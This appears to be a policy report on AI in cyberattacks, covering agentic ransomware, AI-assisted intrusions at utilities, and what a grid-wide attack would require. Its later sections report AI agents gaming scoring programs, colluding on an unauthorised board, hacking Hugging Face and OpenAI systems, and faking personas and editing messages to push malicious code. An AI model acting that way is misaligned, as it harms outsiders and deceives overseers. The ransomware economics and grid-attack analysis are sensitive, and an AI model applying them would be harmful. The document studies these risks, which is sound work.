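People did more of the work in the attack than the first headlines suggested. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark's clarification that a person set up the servers, found the first passwords and chose the victim. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought this person looked like an amateur. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes his worry that talk of a self-directed AI draws attention away from somebody the police could hold responsible.

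Sysdig's evidence for autonomy is mostly the speed of the corrections and the explanatory notes throughout the code, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that nobody was directing the model, because a programming agent corrects its mistakes just as quickly when a person is watching and occasionally typing an instruction. Clark acknowledges that Sysdig could not see how the operator had configured the agent.

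An attack can be autonomous even if a person chooses the victim and prepares the servers beforehand, as long as nobody directs the agent after it starts. It is unclear whether this attack qualifies, because Sysdig did not see the agent find the password for the database server and does not know where it came from. The agent may have done the rest alone if the operator supplied the password at the start, but the attack was AI-orchestrated if the operator supplied it partway through. The published evidence does not show which happened, so "AI-orchestrated, and possibly autonomous" is a safer label than "the first autonomous ransomware".

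JADEPUFFER may well be the first published case of an agent carrying out most of a real attack that included encryption. Claude had already done much of the work in the 2025 extortion campaign, but with more human direction and without encrypting anything. However, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, neither the victim nor the police nor another security company had confirmed Sysdig's account when the story broke, and Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks.

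### The operator returns

On 20 July Sysdig reported that the operator had returned to the same entry server. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) connects the two attacks through an email address in both ransom notes. This time the operator brought EncForge, a finished program designed to encrypt trained AI models and the data behind them, along with many ordinary files. Sysdig estimates that replacing one such model would cost $75,000 to $500,000.

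EncForge fixed the worst mistake of the first attack by saving the encryption key in a form that the criminals could unlock later. It could not send data out, and Clark found no signs of theft and no website for leaking files. The criminals could therefore threaten victims only with the loss of their data, and a victim with good backups can ignore that threat.

The agent again recovered from failure. When it could not download EncForge to the server, it wrote six versions of a workaround in less than five and a half minutes.

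The second attack divided the work more sensibly. In the first, the agent improvised the encryption and discarded the key. In the second, its job was to deliver an existing program, as human affiliates do for a ransomware platform. Encryption has to work the same way every time, so it suits a program tested in advance, while an agent's ability to improvise is more useful inside an unfamiliar network. This arrangement would avoid many of the failures that ZeroFox describes.

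ZeroFox sees the return as a sign that the operator can improve its tools in three weeks. But three weeks is roughly the time between Sysdig's two reports, which doesn't show how long EncForge took to develop. ZeroFox accepts that the operator may have had EncForge before the first attack. It is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

### What cheaper labour would change

Criminals attack when they expect the ransom to cover their costs. Suppose a skilled criminal spends $6,000 in time and expenses on each attempt, and one attempt in 20 ends in a payment. Suppose also that each payment costs another $5,000 to negotiate and launder. These numbers are invented. The criminal has to spend 20 × $6,000 = $120,000 on attempts for every payment, so the smallest ransom that breaks even is $125,000. In general:

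Break-even ransom = (cost of an attempt ÷ chance of payment) + cost of handling the payment

Suppose an agent reduces the cost of an attempt to $600, including some human supervision. For comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168 in computing alone.

| | Cost of an attempt | Attempts that end in payment | Break-even ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | $6,000 | 1 in 20 | $125,000 |
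| Agent, equally successful | $600 | 1 in 20 | $17,000 |
| Agent, less successful | $600 | 1 in 100 | $65,000 |
| Agent, much less successful | $600 | 1 in 400 | $245,000 |

In this example, an agent could still break even at the same ransom with one payment in 200 attempts, a tenth of the skilled person's success rate. Criminals can therefore tolerate a lot of failure, but the last row shows that an agent that loses the key every time would never break even, however little it cost.

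Raz and colleagues expect automation to make attacks on smaller organisations profitable by lowering the break-even ransom. They cite an average payout of more than $2 million in 2025, when gangs favoured large organisations. A dental practice that could never pay $125,000 might be able to pay $17,000. FunkSec, a group that appeared in late 2024 and probably used AI to help write its software, may be an early example of the shift to smaller victims. According to ZeroFox, it demanded about $10,000 on average and claimed more than 85 victims in a single month. Researchers suspected the group of padding its output with old stolen data, so its count of victims may be too high.

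The number of attacks could grow faster than the number of payments. If each attempt needs half an hour of a person's attention, one criminal could supervise 80 attempts in a 40-hour week, where the skilled person managed one. At one payment per 100 attempts, the criminal would average 0.8 payments a week, compared with 0.05 for the skilled person. That is 16 times as many payments from 80 times as many attempts. Many organisations that paid nothing would still have to rebuild their systems or deal with stolen records.

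A botched attack can also do more damage than a competent one. A professional gang wants the victim's files to be recoverable so that it can charge for their return. If an AI agent loses the decryption key, the files are lost permanently, as they were in the 2017 NotPetya attack, and the victim may not find out until after paying.

Agents also leave defenders less time. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, told ITPro that serious damage now follows the first warning within seconds. Judging by Sysdig's record, minutes would be more accurate, since the agent spent about eight minutes on one search of the database server. Even so, a company whose staff read the alert the next morning would be far too late.

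Attackers may come to choose victims less for their wealth and more for their neglected systems. JADEPUFFER used only familiar techniques, and some of the weaknesses it exploited were years old. A skilled criminal has little reason to spend a day on a forgotten server that may contain nothing valuable, but an AI agent can search it for just the cost of the computing. Clark therefore expects more attacks on old, unpatched systems. This seems plausible, but a single case cannot show that it is happening.

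### What still limits criminals

Ransomware makes money only if victims believe that paying will help. ZeroFox therefore expects established groups such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit to be slow to hand over whole attacks to AI. These groups depend on negotiated payments and working decryption tools, and a few stories about lost keys could cost them more than an AI agent would save. Careless newcomers have less reputation to protect, but they could still hurt the established groups, because a victim who has heard that AI-run gangs lose the keys may refuse to pay anyone.

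Criminals can avoid the decryption problem by stealing data instead, as the criminal behind the 2025 campaign did with Claude. Europol reports that many victims would rather pay to keep their data secret than to recover it, so unreliable encryption limits criminals less than it first appears. The criminal still needs data that the victim cares about, and an agent's exaggerated claims about what it stole make a weak threat because victims can ask for proof.

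Negotiation may be harder to automate than the break-in. When a command fails, the server returns an error message and the agent can try again within seconds, whereas a company's lawyers may take days to reply and may be stalling while engineers restore the backups. Models can write the messages, but an agent that accepted a tiny offer or sent the wrong payment address could waste a successful attack, so a gang has good reason to keep a person involved. If each negotiation takes that person several days, running 80 attacks a week is of limited use. Fixed, low prices would reduce the need to bargain but would mean giving up the large ransoms that the biggest gangs depend on.

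Criminals must also turn the money into something they can spend without the police finding them. Investigators can follow Bitcoin payments, and the US government recovered part of Colonial Pipeline's ransom. Criminals who use AI still need the wallets, rented servers and email accounts that connect a crime to a person. More attacks leave more of these traces, and an agent can add to them by writing explanations of its aims into its code. JADEPUFFER's operator kept the same email address even after Sysdig published it. None of this helps much if the criminal lives in a country that will not make an arrest.

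AI companies can stop some attacks by closing accounts, as Anthropic did in both of its 2025 cases. Criminals can get around this by buying stolen access to commercial models, so that someone else is billed and suspected. ZeroFox describes a growing trade in such access. Criminals can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, which doesn't require an account.

As of 7 August 2026, ZeroFox had not seen anyone selling a complete kit for agent-run ransomware. Criminal forums offered chatbots without safety restrictions for around $50 a month, but these could not carry out an intrusion by themselves. ZeroFox compares agent-run ransomware with double extortion, which one group introduced in late 2019 and at least 15 had adopted by the end of 2020. It expects new criminal methods to spread widely within 12 to 18 months. It also expects agents to bring in new criminals without replacing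 the existing gangs.

Forums are a poor place to look for the most capable groups, because they have no reason to advertise a tool that gives them an advantage. Amateurs are more likely to make mistakes that researchers notice, so the public cases may make AI-run extortion look clumsier than it is. ZeroFox thinks this is likely, but it sells threat intelligence, and hidden successes are hard to confirm.

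## Reports of AI used against water and power utilities

News reports in 2026 linked AI to several attacks on water and power utilities, but only one case has detailed public evidence of what an AI model did. In that case, an intruder at a Mexican water utility used Claude, which found a possible way into the control systems but failed to get through. US agencies have said that unnamed attackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers, though the agencies reported no damage. Other attackers disrupted American water systems and a small British power plant, but nobody has published evidence that they used AI.

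| Case | How well AI's part is established | Effect on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Well: investigators recovered the AI-written tools | None found |
| Scripts for Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Partly: five US agencies assert it but have not published their evidence | None reported |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Not established | Stopped pumps, lost pressure and some flooding |
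| British power plant, July 2026 | Not established | One small generator offline for four days |

### The Monterrey water utility

In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from a hacking campaign against Mexican government organisations. Gambit asked Dragos to help with one of the victims, a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them attack scripts that AI had written.

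The attacker used two commercial AI products, with Claude planning the intrusion and building the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models processing the collected data and writing up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote grew to 17,000 lines, and Claude kept revising it when parts failed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit found that AI did the vast majority of the technical work in the wider campaign, in which hundreds of millions of citizens' records were stolen. But the attackers broke into several victims' systems manually.

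After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office, worked out its purpose and judged it an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation and then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control network.

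According to Dragos, the attacker had not set out to find industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. The attacker came to steal records but ended up trying to reach a city's water controls because Claude had identified them. The intrusion was AI-orchestrated because a person chose the victim and gave Claude its task, while Claude picked out the industrial target itself.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that utilities need monitoring because passwords and firewalls no longer protect them well enough, although a password was enough protection in this case. Dragos also reports two findings that are less helpful to its business. It has not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure on their own in real attacks, and it found that current models give attackers no new methods against industrial equipment.

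### The scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies issued a joint warning, numbered AA26-231A, about attacks on a widely used family of PLCs. The US National Security Agency's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write scripts and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts exploit known flaws and weak logins on controllers reachable from the internet, and can read and change a controller's program and data. Energy is among the industries the attackers have targeted most.

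The agencies believe the attackers are studying the equipment and testing their tools so that they can disrupt the equipment later. The attackers have read data from controllers and written data to them, but the agencies do not report any damage.

The agencies also say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. They give no measurements to support this, and do not say how they know that AI wrote the scripts or which model the attackers used. AI probably did play a part, since five intelligence agencies signed the warning and such agencies often have good reasons to keep their evidence secret. Outsiders can't check how large that part was. The agencies describe AI helping with programming, and do not suggest that an AI agent ran any of the attacks.

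Some press coverage went much further. The headline of TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attacks on American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", although the agencies gave no figure for the scale. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, is more accurate. It describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

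### The attacks on American water systems

The attacks that did the most visible damage came three weeks before the Siemens warning. On a Monday in late July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

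Hackers had attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota that week. At least 12 states reported attacks on water systems (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*), and CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems targeted in July (Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*).

Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told PBS News Hour that the hackers had caused disruption in a very small number of cases. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026).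 Nobody appears to have fallen ill. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall another attack that hit so many targets at once and had real effects on operations.

The hackers seem to have needed little skill. McLaughlin reports that they targeted devices on the open internet, such as those still using factory passwords. Sources quoted in 6abc's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026) instead blamed a flaw in widely used software, and each account could be true of different victims. The FBI found that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one could work on others.

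None of this requires AI, and McLaughlin's long account mentions no use of it by the attackers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) has the closest published connection, reporting that the type of device in the Siemens warning also played a key role in the water attacks. But two groups of hackers can attack the same type of device, especially one so common and so often badly protected.

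### The British power plant

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" (Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). He also called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power (Envirotec, *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*, 2026). The British government has not publicly blamed Iran or named the plant.

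Other newspapers soon ran the story, but SecurityWeek points out that they relied largely on the Telegraph and that officials had released almost nothing. The Telegraph reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had been told of the incident, but The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) says the centre was understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the plant was too small to count as regulated, which would fit the minister's description.

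Nobody has published how the hackers got in or what equipment they reached, so there is no evidence either way on whether they used AI. It is also unclear why the plant stayed offline for so long. The hackers may have damaged something, or the owner may have kept the plant shut as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did with its pipeline.

Britain's grid lost only one small generator, which other plants could easily replace. The four days are therefore not the length of a blackout, unlike the hours reported for the Ukrainian attacks.

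### How separate events became one story

American agencies issued an earlier warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026), in April 2026 and updated it on 22 July. They blame a group tied to Iran for disrupting industrial controllers at American organisations since at least March. Some of the group's changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without its operators knowing. The agencies say the hackers connected to the controllers with the manufacturers' programming software.

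The April warning names Iran and describes hacking methods that do not involve AI. The August warning describes AI-written scripts without naming a culprit. Neither warning says that Iran is using AI to attack American utilities, though this could be true, since both mention the same Siemens model.

Sabin's article presents the water attacks, the British plant and the AI-written scripts as parts of one trend, but distinguishes what is known about each. It quotes Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks, who has "medium confidence" that the same hackers carried out the American and British attacks. Even if he is right, that would not show that the hackers used AI in either country.

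The Washington Free Beacon opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* discusses the British plant and the American water attacks, then turns to the dangers of AI hacking programs. It calls the British intrusion the most successful known attack of its kind, although hackers had blacked out parts of Ukraine twice by the end of 2016.

The Mexican case has also been misreported. Expert Insights' *Anthropic's Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to late 2024 and attributes it to a group called Bauxite Limeade. Dragos dates it to January 2026 and found no connection to any group it tracks. "Bauxite" is another name for CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so a reader who recognised the name could wrongly count Monterrey as an Iranian attack.

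### Why it is hard to tell who, or what, was responsible

US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States and Iran had been fighting for five months, which gave Iran a motive. SAN's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that the methods also resembled those of CyberAv3ngers, which broke into water-system controllers in 2023. The resemblance is weak evidence, because anyone can try a factory password. Hackers can also hide their location by renting servers in other countries.

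Tracing an attack to an AI tool can be hard because a controller receives the same command whether a person or a model wrote the script. Investigators can look for odd comments in the code, as CERT Polska did after the attacks in Poland, but an attacker can delete them. The attacker's working files, such as those Gambit recovered in Mexico, are much better evidence. An AI company's records of its customers' requests can also help, but there are none if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

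Small utilities are also unlikely to have kept much evidence. State officials told McLaughlin that they still had a lot of work to do before they could see what was happening inside local systems. So the lack of evidence for AI in the water attacks is only a weak reason to think the hackers did not use it. Many programmers now use AI routinely, and some hackers surely do too. Whether the hackers in these attacks used AI matters less than whether they could have done the same damage without it.

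### What AI seems to add

The experts Sabin interviewed think AI reduces the time and knowledge attackers need to exploit old weaknesses, but has not created a new way of breaking in. Mueller said hackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. These experts mostly work for companies that sell security products, and none offered measurements. But their view matches what Dragos found in Monterrey, where Claude read the documentation for an attacker who knew little about industrial systems.

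AI probably adds less where security is very poor. An attacker who can log in with a factory password and stop a pump needs little expert help, although AI could still speed up the work and let one person attack more sites. Expert help is more valuable for changes like those in the April warning, where the hackers had to understand the controller's program well enough to disable safety functions while leaving other parts of it working.

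Laboratory tests, including Booz Allen's, suggest the same. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes another test, in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers. But Booz Allen's agents relied heavily on default passwords, which failed when Claude tried them at Monterrey.

The Monterrey attack is also a poor guide to what newer models can do. The attacker used models available by February 2026, and models from that time did far worse on the Cooling Tower range than Mythos Preview did a few months later. With a newer model, the same attacker might have found another way past the login, if the model's safeguards had allowed it.

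Nobody has publicly traced a blackout to AI. The hackers who caused disruption in 2026 mostly affected small sites, and workers could often restore service by hand. In the one well-documented case of AI trying to access a utility's controls, it did not reach the equipment.

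## Attacks by AI agents that no person ordered

In the real attacks described so far, a person picked the victim. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic and AISI soon found that agents in their own tests had also attacked outsiders. All these agents were trying to complete tasks that people had set them, and none seems to have aimed for money or physical damage for its own sake. A blackout or extortion campaign that no person ordered would therefore take several steps beyond these incidents.

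### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents acting without human direction attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, calls it the first publicly known case of AI models escaping a test environment and hacking another company.

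METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, then examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The message board began with an agent that had decided it could not solve its task legitimately. Within about four hours, the agents had a method that produced the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.

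That was also the main reason for attacking Hugging Face, judging by the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Most often they wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some wanted the answers to particular tasks, or logins and shared computers. After one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others used it within hours to take data and look for deeper access. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and continued to do so after 13 July.

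The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes eight lines of work within the agents' attack, and one agent that assigned research on cheating to others so that they would not duplicate each other's work. Some agents recognised that their evaluators had not intended any of this, but none alerted a human. A few of them stayed out of the attack, while others joined after their peers urged them to.

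Commentators disagree about whether such agents can want anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to describing them as excited or desperate because he thinks they experience nothing. But a motive can also mean the purpose that best explains what an agent did and wrote, and in that sense the agents' motive was to get a passing score. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

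The investigation was narrow. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts METR's text, says that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Nearly all their data came from one week, although agents had been using such message boards since May. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded its safeguards and the extent of the break-in from the investigation. About 95 percent of the activity came from an unreleased internal OpenAI model, so the attack is weak evidence about the products customers can buy.

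When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, American models' safety restrictions got in the way, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House had finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit is one way to deter attacks that nobody ordered, because it holds the developer responsible.

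### Agents that targeted real people

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems. Agents working on a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none.

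In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But in several cases, only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

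AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters and never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes targeted outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

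AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of discovering the problem, then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that most testing could resume. By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. In its incident report, AISI had also promised to check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

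### How often agents break the rules

A week before it discovered that incident, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models take forbidden shortcuts. The study counts an action as cheating if it is prohibited or outside the task, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow. All five models cheated in some of their hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

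The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an AI monitor that could miss some attempts. But these are not rates of attacks on outsiders, since many of the shortcuts were mild, such as searching the web for the answer. In a much more serious case, a model given a task that was accidentally impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security.

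More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, so AISI concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Developers may therefore be able to reduce cheating. But a low rate in one model is weak evidence that its successors will behave well. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five, yet Mythos 5, a later model in the same series, took most of the actions against real people. Asking a model whether it has cheated doesn't help much either, because the models described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time.

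Anthropic's own records suggest how much the circumstances matter. The company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which a model broke into real outside systems. That is about one run in 69 million, compared with 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 at AISI. The comparison is rough, because fewer than 2 percent of Anthropic's transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access. All seven runs were hacking tests in which the company had told the model it was offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

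### Did the agents know the targets were real?

In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In July, it had taken roughly the view that the models mistook real companies for part of an exercise, because they kept writing that they were in a simulation. If the agents did make that mistake, better test design would prevent most of these attacks.

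The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the results from the attack one at a time, without the earlier context. The researchers also reran the attack with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

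*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same in simulations of AISI's incident. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

Other models were easier to stop. During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

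Newer Claude models also behave better in simulations. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being in a test explains the improvement. In September, by contrast, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

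This confusion could matter especially for utilities, because researchers test agents on simulated water plants and industrial control systems. An agent that reached a real facility or system might have some reason to think it was another test.

### From a test score to a blackout

An agent given a harmless goal may attack an outsider that has something useful for that goal, as Hugging Face seemed to. The argument that such incidents could lead to an attack on a grid therefore does not assume that the agent hates people or wants a blackout. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by a model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm, alongside misuse by people. CNAS expects such failures to have far greater consequences as models become more capable.

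The Hugging Face agents also worked together in large numbers for days, as agents attacking a grid would have to. But they attacked only one company and sometimes interfered with one another.

The argument is weakest in explaining what goal would lead an agent to cause a blackout. It is hard to think of an ordinary task that would be easiest to do by blacking out a region, and a blackout might cut off the computers the agents were running on. An agent whose goal was only to get a better score, a password or a file would have no reason to continue after getting it.

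Accidental damage at a single site is much easier to imagine. An agent doing legitimate work for a utility could reach live equipment and accidentally stop a pump or open a breaker, much as Opus 4.7 deleted the records of a company it had no permission to touch. Such an accident could endanger people at the site, but the N-1 rule is meant to keep a single failure from spreading.

It would take less for an agent to turn to extortion without orders, because money is useful for many tasks. During its attack, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use other people's logins for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and carried on. An agent that needed something more expensive, such as more computing power, might try harder to steal money.

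Even then, extortion would be a slow way to get the money, since negotiating a ransom can take days and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Stealing a password or someone else's computing time would be quicker. The slowness will matter less if companies leave agents running for weeks with their own budgets. AISI (2026) cites the growing use of models for long, unsupervised tasks as a reason to study these failures.

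Sceptics can also point out that in all the break-ins, people had told the agents to hack something, and that the models at AISI and Anthropic ran without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

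Those filters help less inside an AI company, where staff run unreleased models and may switch the protections off. Agents also break rules outside hacking tests. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI model, known for its work on a famous mathematics problem, got out of its restricted environment during internal use and posted results to a public website that OpenAI had put off limits. The model was doing ordinary work and attacked nobody.

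Researchers also disagree about how more advanced systems will fail. An Anthropic paper, discussed by Tech Policy Press, argues that these systems will fail unpredictably on hard tasks rather than consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, a secret campaign lasting months is less likely, but sudden damage by an agent with access to live equipment is no less likely. The Hugging Face agents match this description only partly, because they pursued the same mistaken idea about the scoring program for days.

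Present evidence suggests that an agent might well disrupt a single poorly protected site without orders, or steal money it needs for a task. A regional blackout that nobody ordered is far less likely, because no known incident shows why an agent would cause one. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to record these incidents and have the agents' motives investigated in the worst cases, ideally by outsiders. An agent that collected money or access it did not need for its task would be much stronger evidence of this danger than another agent that broke into a system to improve its test score.

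## What a catastrophic grid attack would require and what AI would add

An AI agent that stopped one turbine would cause a local emergency, but a national disaster would take many such successes at once. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works out what attackers would have to achieve for a cyberattack to do $100 billion of damage. Matthew van der Merwe and Luca Righetti wrote the paper in 2026 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. They found that the hardest part would be running many different attacks together.

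### How large a $100 billion blackout is

GovAI estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, or about $143 of damage per person-day. The American economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate implies that a blackout eliminates a little over half of normal output.

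The middle version of the Lloyd's scenario gives a similar rate, about $173 per person-day, if only direct losses count. Its wider losses over five years give a much higher rate, at which a blackout affecting 100 million people would cost $100 billion in about a day and a half. The 2003 blackout supports the lower rate, since it cost an estimated $100 to $250 for each of the roughly 40 million Americans affected, most of whom had power again in about a day.

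According to GovAI, the scenario is four orders of magnitude larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, or about 10,000 times as large. The 2015 attack in Ukraine gives roughly that ratio. It cut off about 225,000 customers for six hours at most:

225,000 customers × 6/24 of a day = 56,250 customer-days

700,000,000 ÷ 56,250 ≈ 12,400

The comparison is rough, since it counts customers rather than people and most of them probably waited less than six hours.

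The worst recent accident, the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025, fell far short of GovAI's scenario. Nearly 60 million people live in mainland Spain and Portugal, and almost all of them had power again within 19 hours. That amounts to fewer than 50 million person-days without power, and the attackers would have to cause at least 14 times as many.

### Two ways to keep the power off

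GovAI analyses two routes to a blackout of this size. In one, attackers physically damage critical equipment, and the power stays off until engineers repair or replace it. The attackers would have to defeat the protection on each machine, and the earlier calculation from the Lloyd's figures suggests they would need to damage about 270 generators in the north-east alone.

In the other, the attackers trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. A few failures on a bad day might be enough to trigger the blackout, as in Ohio in 2003. Sustaining it is harder, because the attackers would have to obstruct the recovery for days or frighten the operators into leaving undamaged equipment switched off.

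*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how fast an attacker does damage with how fast the victim recovers. Suppose an attack disables 200 sites and crews restore 40 a day. Without further attacks, every site is working again after five days. To keep 200 sites down for a week, the attackers would have to disable another 40 each day, or 280 more in total. They could try to hit restored sites again, but they could not reach any that crews had switched to manual operation and disconnected from remote access. AI agents could speed up the attack, but they would also run out of connected sites sooner.

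### Many skills and many targets

According to GovAI, both routes are limited by the attackers' ability to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, not by any one especially difficult technical step. The attackers need people who can break into office networks, people who understand each control system and people who know how the whole grid will respond. They also have to keep the work secret until the attack begins.

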